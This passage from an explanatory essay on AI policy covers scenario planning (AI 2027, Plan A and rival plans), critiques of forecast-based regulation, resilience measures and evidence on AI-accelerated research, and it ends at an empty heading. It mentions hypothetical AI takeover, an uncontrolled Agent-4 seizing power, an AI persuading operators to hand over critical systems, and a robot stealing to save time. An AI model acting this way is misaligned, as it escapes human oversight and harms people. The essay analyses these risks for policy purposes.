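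### Doing without probabilities

The British officials and CFG both chose not to say how likely their scenarios are. Critics object that such scenario sets can't settle trade-offs, because if a policy helps in one future and hurts in another, an official needs to know which future is more likely. Convergence Analysis accepts this, saying that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario but that planners will more often have to decide which scenarios are more probable.

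The policy table supports the critics, because the best policy depends on how likely each scenario is, and more detailed stories wouldn't help an official work that out. Suppose Augmented Growth has a 50% chance and the other two scenarios share the rest. Light rules then have the best average score if the chance of Take-Off is below 25%, and preparing to stop does better above that. Slowing by agreement never has the best score outright unless Take-Off is more likely than not.

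Choosing by the worst score or by regret still depends on judgements about probability, however rough. Without the Take-Off column, light rules would win on every test, and somebody had to decide that Take-Off was plausible enough to include and that some even worse future was not. It is better to make such judgements openly, where others can dispute them.

Defenders of scenarios can reply that, as in the earlier choice between A and B, an official only needs to know whether the chance is above or below a threshold, in this case 25%. Forecasters who disagree about much else may still agree on that. If they don't, as with the AI researchers whose survey answers fell on both sides of the same figure, the official at least knows which disagreement matters. Scenarios help by showing which policies to compare and where each one fails, so that forecasters can concentrate on the few numbers that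 affect the choice.

Some measures also involve less of a trade-off. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government, better testing of AI systems, tracking of AI progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. If it arrives late, the main loss is that governments paid for these measures early. But Sarma and colleagues warn that the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people don't pursue as a result.

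How much is lost by being careful therefore matters as much as the chance of disaster. Preparing to stop scores 2 points lower than light rules in Slow Burn and 1 point lower in Augmented Growth. If those gaps were twice as large, preparing would be worthwhile only if the chance of Take-Off exceeded 37.5%. An official who can't get a better forecast of takeoff can still improve the decision by finding out how much testing and monitoring would cost, which is much easier to study.

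## Writing one future out in detail to test a plan

In the table of policies, preparing to stop scored 5 in Take-Off. That score rests on assumptions about how the government finds the dangerous project, whether it acts in time and what foreign rivals do meanwhile, but a planner using a short scenario can skip those questions. The AI Futures Project thinks planners should answer them in writing. It works out one future from start to finish, with dates and numbers, because gaps in a plan are hard to miss when someone has to write what happens next.

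### AI 2027

The group first used the method to make a forecast. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025 but improve enough to automate AI research in 2027. This speeds up progress, and superintelligence arrives within the year. With a Chinese competitor close behind, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using a system it may not control. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of AI, but a small group ends up with power that nobody can take away.

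Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then what seemed most likely to happen next, and continued this way until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started over. They based many of the numbers on trends. For instance, a model in the scenario called Agent-1 takes about 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises for the behaviour of governments and companies. More than 100 people gave them feedback.

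The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then added the slowdown ending, which took several attempts, to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. The two endings therefore don't have equal standing as forecasts, because only the race ending followed their best guesses.

The 2027 in the title was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, and their medians were later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when they finished and that the other authors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose AGI has a 2% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, yet there is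 an even chance that AGI arrives after 2030. Events have so far run somewhat behind the story, but an early date is still a demanding test of a plan because it leaves the least time to prepare.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* took the method from forecasting and used it to test policy proposals. In *scenario scrutiny*, a writer takes a proposal, writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and notes where the story becomes hard to write. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every government and company is already doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing. A treaty fails that test if it works only because China never looks for a way around it.

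One plan tested this way is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. The test is set in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 internally. Agent-4 makes AI research 50 times faster, but OpenBrain doesn't know whether it is aligned. DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it cripples its own research and DeepCent takes the lead. The threat of a lawsuit barely affects this choice, because no outsider has yet suffered any harm to sue over, and if Agent-4 seizes power there will be no working court to hear the case. The law may have kept some risky products off the market earlier, but it doesn't solve the main problem in this story.

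The paper accepts that the answer depends on the story. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can write a story in which the courts still work and liability makes companies more careful. The two sides can then argue about which future is more plausible. For a modest policy that isn't expected to fix everything, the paper suggests writing a future in which the policy does make a difference, then asking how much the original story had to change.

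Scrutiny also changed their own plans. While drafting their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best programmers. Then they noticed that inspectors would need monitoring technology, much of which didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their current policy priorities too. This is better evidence for the method than the liability example, because they found a fault in a plan they wanted to succeed.

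Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates that a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but shouldn't treat as enough reason to sign the contract. The question about equilibrium also has limits. One reader objected that national leaders often ignore their countries' interests, and that a public insult could shift American policy a long way. The project allows for leaders who act against their countries' interests as long as the writer gives a reason, which leaves a lot to the writer's judgement in a story about presidents.

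### Plan A

The group then put a plan of its own into this form, *AI 2040: Plan A*. At the most basic level it is an arms control deal, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* puts it. The story runs as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Chip makers and owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.
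2. In 2030 research restarts under four principles. Besides slowing down, opening up research and letting more companies catch up, countries keep progress reversible. It comes mainly from larger data centres, which people can switch off, because nobody can recall a better algorithm once it leaks. Customers' use of AI stays private.
3. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and countries stop making it more capable. Under heavy guard, these systems work on alignment.
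4. In 2040 regulators trust the best systems enough to hand over more control, and a careful move to superintelligence begins.

To discourage cheating, each country builds its new data centres where the other could destroy them. America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. The scenario's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

They also had to consider chips that inspectors never find. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, reports the team's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then. The decade figure assumes that nobody discovers a radically more efficient kind of AI. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*,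 one of the authors replied that such leaps have been rare at much lower levels of computing power.

The AI Futures Project separates what it recommends from what it predicts would follow, but some events in the story fit neither group. According to Alexander, America chooses wisely because the authors decided it would, while every other country has to behave believably.

| Event in the story | Status |
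|---|---|
| The United States offers China a deal | Recommended |
| China accepts | Plausible, in the authors' view |
| The American economy grows about 50% in 2032 | Predicted by the authors' economic model, with little confidence in the exact figure |
| In 2032 American adults receive $45,000 each and people elsewhere $1,200 on average | A concession to politics, which the authors don't consider fair |
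| Superintelligence follows soon after the 2040 handover | Chosen to keep the story moving |

The year in the title is therefore one of the parts the authors mean least literally. Alexander wrote that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of superintelligence, people should give them until 2100. A reader who knows only the title could easily think the authors want superintelligence by 2040 whatever happens.

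### Plans B, C, D and S

Eli Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, compare Plan A with other courses the United States could take, assuming that the country attempts each plan from early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that could seize power. The last column gives the range among five authors.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
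|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down under a verified deal | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

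All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. He called this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but still thinks every alternative is worse.

The authors disagree much more about the race in Plan D than about Plan A. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Switching from D to A would therefore raise that chance by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's figures and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Greenblatt's smaller gain is still large, but worries about what the plan could do wrong weigh more heavily against it.

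The exact figures deserve little weight. Greenblatt (2025) estimated a 7% risk of takeover under an earlier Plan A, with ten years of international cooperation. In 2026, all five authors put the risk at 19% or higher. The two plans aren't identical, but the change is large. Lifland has little confidence in his precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D.

Plan S is a closer rival to Plan A. The authors think it might even be better, and it is simpler, so regulators would be less likely to bungle it. The authors still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less safety research done. Someone who expects a US–China deal to last, or who thinks alignment is extremely hard, could reasonably choose Plan S.

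The comparison also favours the plan the team spent most time on. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one author said he had given the alternatives less detail and left their endings open. The team could repair faults it found in Plan A, as it did with the monitoring technology, but it made fewer repairs to the shorter stories. In the Plan C story, talks with China fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, whereas in Plan A it lets them in. The team is entitled to recommend admitting inspectors, but its story can't show that a president who wanted Plan A would manage to do so.

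The day after the launch, the scenario's lead author, Thomas Larsen, asked other people in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) to write rival scenarios in similar depth. He suggested Plan S, domestic regulation first, international limits on AI chips, and a single international project that stays well ahead of everyone else. Full-length versions would make the comparison fairer, especially if people who believe in those plans wrote them.

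### Tool AI and decentralised defence

The Foresight Institute's two hopeful futures start from different ideas of what to build. In the Tool AI scenario, developers make powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act alone, in the hope of gaining many of the benefits people expect from AGI without its risks. The other scenario follows *d/acc* (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), in which many independent groups advance protective technology and better ways for people to coordinate.

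Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts, including Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum for d/acc and the economist Anton Korinek for Tool AI. They chose these two futures because people often mention them but seldom describe them in practical detail. They don't tell readers which one to prefer.

All three paths are meant to avoid a secret race among a few companies to build superintelligence. Plan A accepts that AI will match human experts and relies on a treaty to control the pace. Tool AI avoids the autonomous systems that would make such a treaty necessary. The d/acc scenario shares Plan A's aim of spreading power widely but works from the bottom up, whereas Plan A begins with two governments taking control of the chip supply.

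Under scenario scrutiny, the hardest step comes at a different point in each plan. In Plan A it comes early, when two rivals have to reach an agreement. In Tool AI it recurs every year, because companies are tempted to sell agents that can do a whole job, and those will win customers from companies that sell assistants. Something has to keep removing that advantage, such as a law, strict liability or a bad record of accidents. In a podcast, the Foresight Institute asked the physicist Anthony Aguirre to test the Tool AI scenario against incentives and liability. In d/acc, defences must keep up with the most dangerous project anywhere, and nobody has the authority to stop that project.

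### More detail, less probability

Adding an event to a story can never make it more probable, but often makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although its story required both events.

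*AI 2027* can lead readers to make the same mistake. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, found it vivid and said some of its flourishes reminded him of a thriller. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, and that writers can grow more confident in a story while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes the newer scenario as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty" and expects the real future to be harder for people to understand.

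A common objection to Plan A is that too many unlikely things have to go right. The probability of a whole chain of steps is

$$P(S_1,\dots,S_n)=P(S_1)\,P(S_2\mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n\mid S_1,\dots,S_{n-1}).$$

The steps in Plan A depend on one another. For example, a president who has staked an election on slowing AI down is much more likely to accept inspectors. If ten steps were independent and each had a 70% chance, they would all succeed only about 3% of the time. But suppose there is a 15% chance that a crisis persuades both governments to act, and that each of the ten steps then has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The plan's chance is 0.15 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 9%, which is within the authors' range. A critic has to show that particular steps would stay unlikely even after the earlier ones had succeeded, not just that the plan has many steps.

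Many details can also be wrong without affecting the advice. Larsen gave the example of countries in the story starting to build stronger AI again in January 2030, once they are confident that they can protect their models from theft. The date doesn't matter, because they could wait longer. It matters somewhat more that they can eventually agree on whether protection is possible. If every prescriptive scenario listed the claims it depends on, critics could ignore the other details.

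Some of the most important claims are political. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that leaders would have to see AI as a race with China towards superintelligence by 2028, though most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. He also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave AI companies in private hands. Plan B partly covers this possibility by merging the leading American companies' work into one project under the president, but Plan A's story doesn't cover it.

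### What critics found in Plan A

The most useful criticism came from Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he argued that the plan could make a later race far more dangerous. The plan holds back software progress from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster, a process that would have taken a year takes two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Larsen estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up progress by a factor of 6, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Across that range, a hundredfold increase would shorten the year to between six days and a month.

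The plan's safeguard is the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres, but Davidson doubted that anyone would carry it out. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, America would destroy China's in return, and both economies would suffer enormous damage. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep their data centres. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers by stopping them from attacking, but here it would stop China from enforcing the agreement.

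How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If a race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. If the risk is only 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented runaway progress, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed. Davidson leaned towards limiting data centres first and letting software improve slowly. Countries could build more data centres later if that turned out to be safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they already had. The main drawback, which he considered serious, is that adding computing power is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than improving software, partly because the resulting system's reasoning is easier to read. Software advances are also more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

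The authors knew about the problem, which Davidson had raised when commenting on a draft. Larsen has since invited someone to write a version of Plan A that limits computing power instead. Critics of the 2023 pause letter had already warned that chips would pile up during a pause, so the general point could be seen without a 90-page scenario. But the scenario gave Davidson growth rates to calculate with and a specific safeguard to criticize, and he could propose a specific alternative.

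Other critics object to the story as a whole. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, found the economics weak, which made him wonder about the rest of the imagined world and the policies it supports. The reply expresses confidence only that AI will transform the economy, not in the particular numbers. That is a good defence of the arms control deal, which doesn't need 50% growth, but a weaker one of the payments to citizens, which depend on enormous growth and are part of what would make the deal popular.

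Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, argued that the format locks in assumptions and makes a story look more coherent than it is. He also worried about giving governments more power in the name of transparency. The authors answered that Plan A spreads power and leaves room to learn by trying, and asked critics to compare it with other existing plans rather than "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". That request is reasonable, but the most detailed plan available can still be worse than a vaguer one.

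Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that he possibly regretted having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would be easier to get and would make a deal more likely. This is a significant flaw, because the order of events is one of the things a dated story should test best.

The AI Futures Project considers anchoring on one scenario to be perhaps the biggest risk of its method. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, saw something similar among campaigners for a global pause. He complained that some would give up the chance to carry out Plan C well in order to make Plan A slightly more likely, and he wanted people to prepare for both. Lifland estimates that, compared with a race, Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points and Plan C raises it by 15. Shifting one percentage point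 of probability from a race to Plan A would therefore reduce the risk of a takeover about as much as shifting three points from a race to Plan C. The three-point shift may well be easier to achieve, since Plan C needs one company to slow down for a few weeks or months and doesn't need China's consent.

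## The case for choosing policies that do not depend on forecasts

Lifland's comparison of Plan A, Plan C and a race is only as reliable as his estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on estimates like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to a government restricting people because of an estimate that nobody can justify to those people. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity, or to companies using it for their own decisions.

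### Where a trustworthy probability comes from

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing the class takes judgement, but in car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Tetlock argued that even a country leaving the euro, which had never happened, resembles other failed negotiations and withdrawals from agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

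A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wrecked civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be for the dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Models like Cotra's rest on a loose comparison with the brain, and they don't cover whether people would stay in control.

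That leaves personal judgement as the basis for forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand them over, or that it might seek its resources in space and leave Earth alone. Training in forecasting can't help much when there is so little evidence.

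### Why a good record is not enough

Forecasting skill may not carry over to a new subject, though people often trust a forecaster who has been right before, whatever the reasoning. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should start preparing. Ordinary records are also very weak evidence of how well a forecaster handles tiny probabilities.

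To show this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer risk. The *logarithmic score* gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If G's floor is $\varepsilon$, F's average lead per question is

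$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right]dp\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4},$$

or 0.000025 for a floor of 1%. Luck changes the score on a typical question by thousands of times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to make something like a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of coming out ahead. With the Brier score, which squares each forecaster's error, they would need about a trillion.

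The numbers are this large partly because F and G answer different questions, so G may score better by luck. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A tournament on rare events, such as whether a particular bank fails next month, could therefore show that G exaggerates small risks in banking, but that may be unrelated to G's judgement of AI. The lack of events similar to transformative AI is a more serious obstacle than the number of questions needed.

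Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who worry about existential risk. The scoring rule may also contribute, because the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited. Someone torn equally between one in a million and 1% scores best by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But this isn't necessarily a bias, since the average is also the right number for calculating the expected harm. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

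That burden comes from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on open-weight models, for example, would take something useful from people who see no basis for the risk estimate behind it. When the possible harm is enormous, even a low estimate could justify almost any restriction, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. On this view, governments could still use forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, especially for lower-stakes decisions such as preparing for job losses.

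### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They want governments to choose robust policies and, above all, to build *resilience*, a society's capacity to cope with harm and recover from it.

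They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think such a regime would be brittle, because one leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat it. It would also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw would expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

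*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) uses cybersecurity as its main example of resilience. It points out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more from the tools. The paper recommends AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. Against biological attacks, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI so that others can close the gaps they find. Many of these measures would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

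They also want governments to reduce uncertainty directly. Very little research exists on how criminals and hostile states actually use AI, and the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports. Governments could fund that research, require companies to report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) suggested that AI's unpredictable dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule such action out in their May essay, which was a reply to Thompson. They say a measure needs a stronger case if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release needs less justification by this standard, and they accept that it could give defenders time to prepare.

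In their latest statements, they take rapid progress more seriously than the word "normal" suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published in November to launch a research group, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to stay widely available, and conclude that resilience "must become central". Narayanan said in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

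### Whether a government can avoid probabilities

As Karger points out, decision-makers rely on a probability even when they don't state one. In the earlier choice between A and B, a government that refused to slow AI down because nobody knows the chance of a rapid takeoff would be acting as if it believed the chance was below 25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a court can acquit someone for lack of proof without finding that the person is probably innocent. The analogy explains why a ban should need better evidence than a subsidy. But courts demand strong proof because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. With AI, doing too little could be a far worse mistake than doing too much, and judging how often to expect each mistake again requires estimating probabilities.

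The two authors make forecasts too. They describe slow change as the "median outcome", without giving probabilities, and in their first essay they predict that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader commented under that essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

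Low estimates of the risk need support too, because ignorance makes zero hard to defend as well as 12%. Suppose an official is 99% sure of a view of AI under which the risk is one in a million, but would put the risk at 10% if that view is wrong. The official's overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than the favoured view implies.

A very rough estimate of the risk is enough to judge some policies. Suppose a testing agency costs $1 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if dangerous AI arrived. It is worth building if the chance of dangerous AI arriving is above 0.5%. A restriction that costs $1 trillion and would prevent $4 trillion of damage is worthwhile only if the chance is above 25%. People whose estimates run from 2% to 20% can all support the agency and reject the restriction without settling their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter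 test, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. The agency would pass if it also caught enough ordinary faults in, say, medical software.

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments that wait for unmistakable evidence will have no time left to act on it. If an agency takes four years to build and the evidence arrives two years before the danger, a government that waited will be two years late. They recommend that governments prepare to regulate, without yet doing so, by introducing reporting requirements, protecting whistleblowers, building the capacity to test new models, setting voluntary standards for keeping model weights secure, and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

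Even this plan depends on a forecast that there is a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years or so. LawAI, a legal research institute that has published the same argument, does not defend that assumption in its paper. A real possibility is enough to justify cheap preparations. But Winter and Bullock also say that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth the cost, which is the kind of reasoning that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

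### Whether resilience depends on a forecast

Resilience works only if society can adapt before the harm arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for hospitals and banks, which adopt AI slowly, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and attackers can download an equally capable model after 6. The hospitals would be exposed for 6 months. Restricting access for another 3 months would halve the exposure, and fixing the flaws twice as fast would remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer faster repairs but accept that restrictions may help in the short run.

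Something close to this example has already happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in a few weeks, and that the bottleneck in defence has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. This supports the call for more resilience, but it also shows that the same slowness to change that delays job losses in an organisation can make an attack worse.

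AI companies are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly designed system to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. For instance, a shopping robot that stole paperclips to save time would be shut down and redesigned. But an AI company can use a new model for its own research before any customer sees it. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, according to the company. Adoption took about 15 months at one of the companies where a rapid takeoff would be most likely to start.

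One group of measures in *AI as Normal Technology* openly depends on its forecast. The paper favours more competition and open releases of models, partly so that defenders everywhere have good tools, but it admits that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, which means someone has to keep checking whether AI is still behaving like a normal technology.

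### The evidence at the end of 2026

The evidence still favours slow change across the economy. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup found that 16% of US employees use it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). The economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes the way people are taking up generative AI as boring.

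Similarly, electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Counting users can also exaggerate how much a technology has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis,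 and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that time is running out. Salvaggio (2026) was more sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointing out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions are a strong argument for requiring AI companies to report such evidence, at least to a regulator that can keep it secret.

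Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Since the best possible score is often a perfect one, these figures don't measure how far the models are behind human researchers, but they do suggest that AI can't yet improve itself without people.

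Faster AI research also doesn't have to lead to a rapid takeoff. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that self-improvement is real but won't produce one. Neither the economic figures nor the steady gains on office tasks can settle whether it will. The economic figures are better evidence of how soon most workers will feel the effects of AI.

### What both camps can accept

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) finds that the two camps substantially agree on near-term expectations and policy priorities. Both expect AI to behave mostly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects that essay's view of AI as "deeply wrong" but allows that its policies may be correct, since strong defences are even more necessary if AI is an abnormal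 technology.

The table compares some of the main measures under slow change and under a rapid takeoff.

| Measure | If change is slow | If takeoff is rapid | Can both camps accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing hospitals and power grids, screening DNA orders | Useful against ordinary attackers | Useful if finished in time | Yes |
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection, expertise in government | Better evidence for all AI policy | Earlier warning | Yes |
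| Reports on how much AI speeds up AI research | Little lost | Probably the best early warning | Yes, if the reporting burden is small |
| Testing before release | Gives defenders time | May catch a dangerous system, but not one used only inside a company | Yes if voluntary, less likely if compulsory |
| Promoting open-weight models | Spreads defences and limits monopoly | Makes dangerous AI harder to contain | No |
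| Licences or limits on AI development | Restricts freedom and concentrates the market | May buy time for safety work | No |

The legal power to halt a dangerous project, MIRI's "off switch", falls between these groups. Holding this power would require little sacrifice, but Narayanan and Kapoor fear that each new technology would bring new demands for control, until emergency powers became permanent. Limiting the power to narrow conditions and requiring court review might win over some people on both sides, but a slow review would make the power useless if a project had to be halted within days.

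No compromise of this kind settles what to do about open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so a government can't encourage open releases now and undo them if takeoff turns out to be rapid. It could wait a few months after each new model appears to see what attackers do with it before allowing an open release, but that delay is itself a restriction, and its proper length depends on a forecast of the danger.

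The camps could try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement regularly, and governments could use the results as a trigger for reviewing their plans. But the results may well be ambiguous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If the evidence stays unclear, Narayanan and Kapoor's principle favours leaving developers free, while the AI Futures Project would already have them pause.

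## How accurate AI forecasts have been

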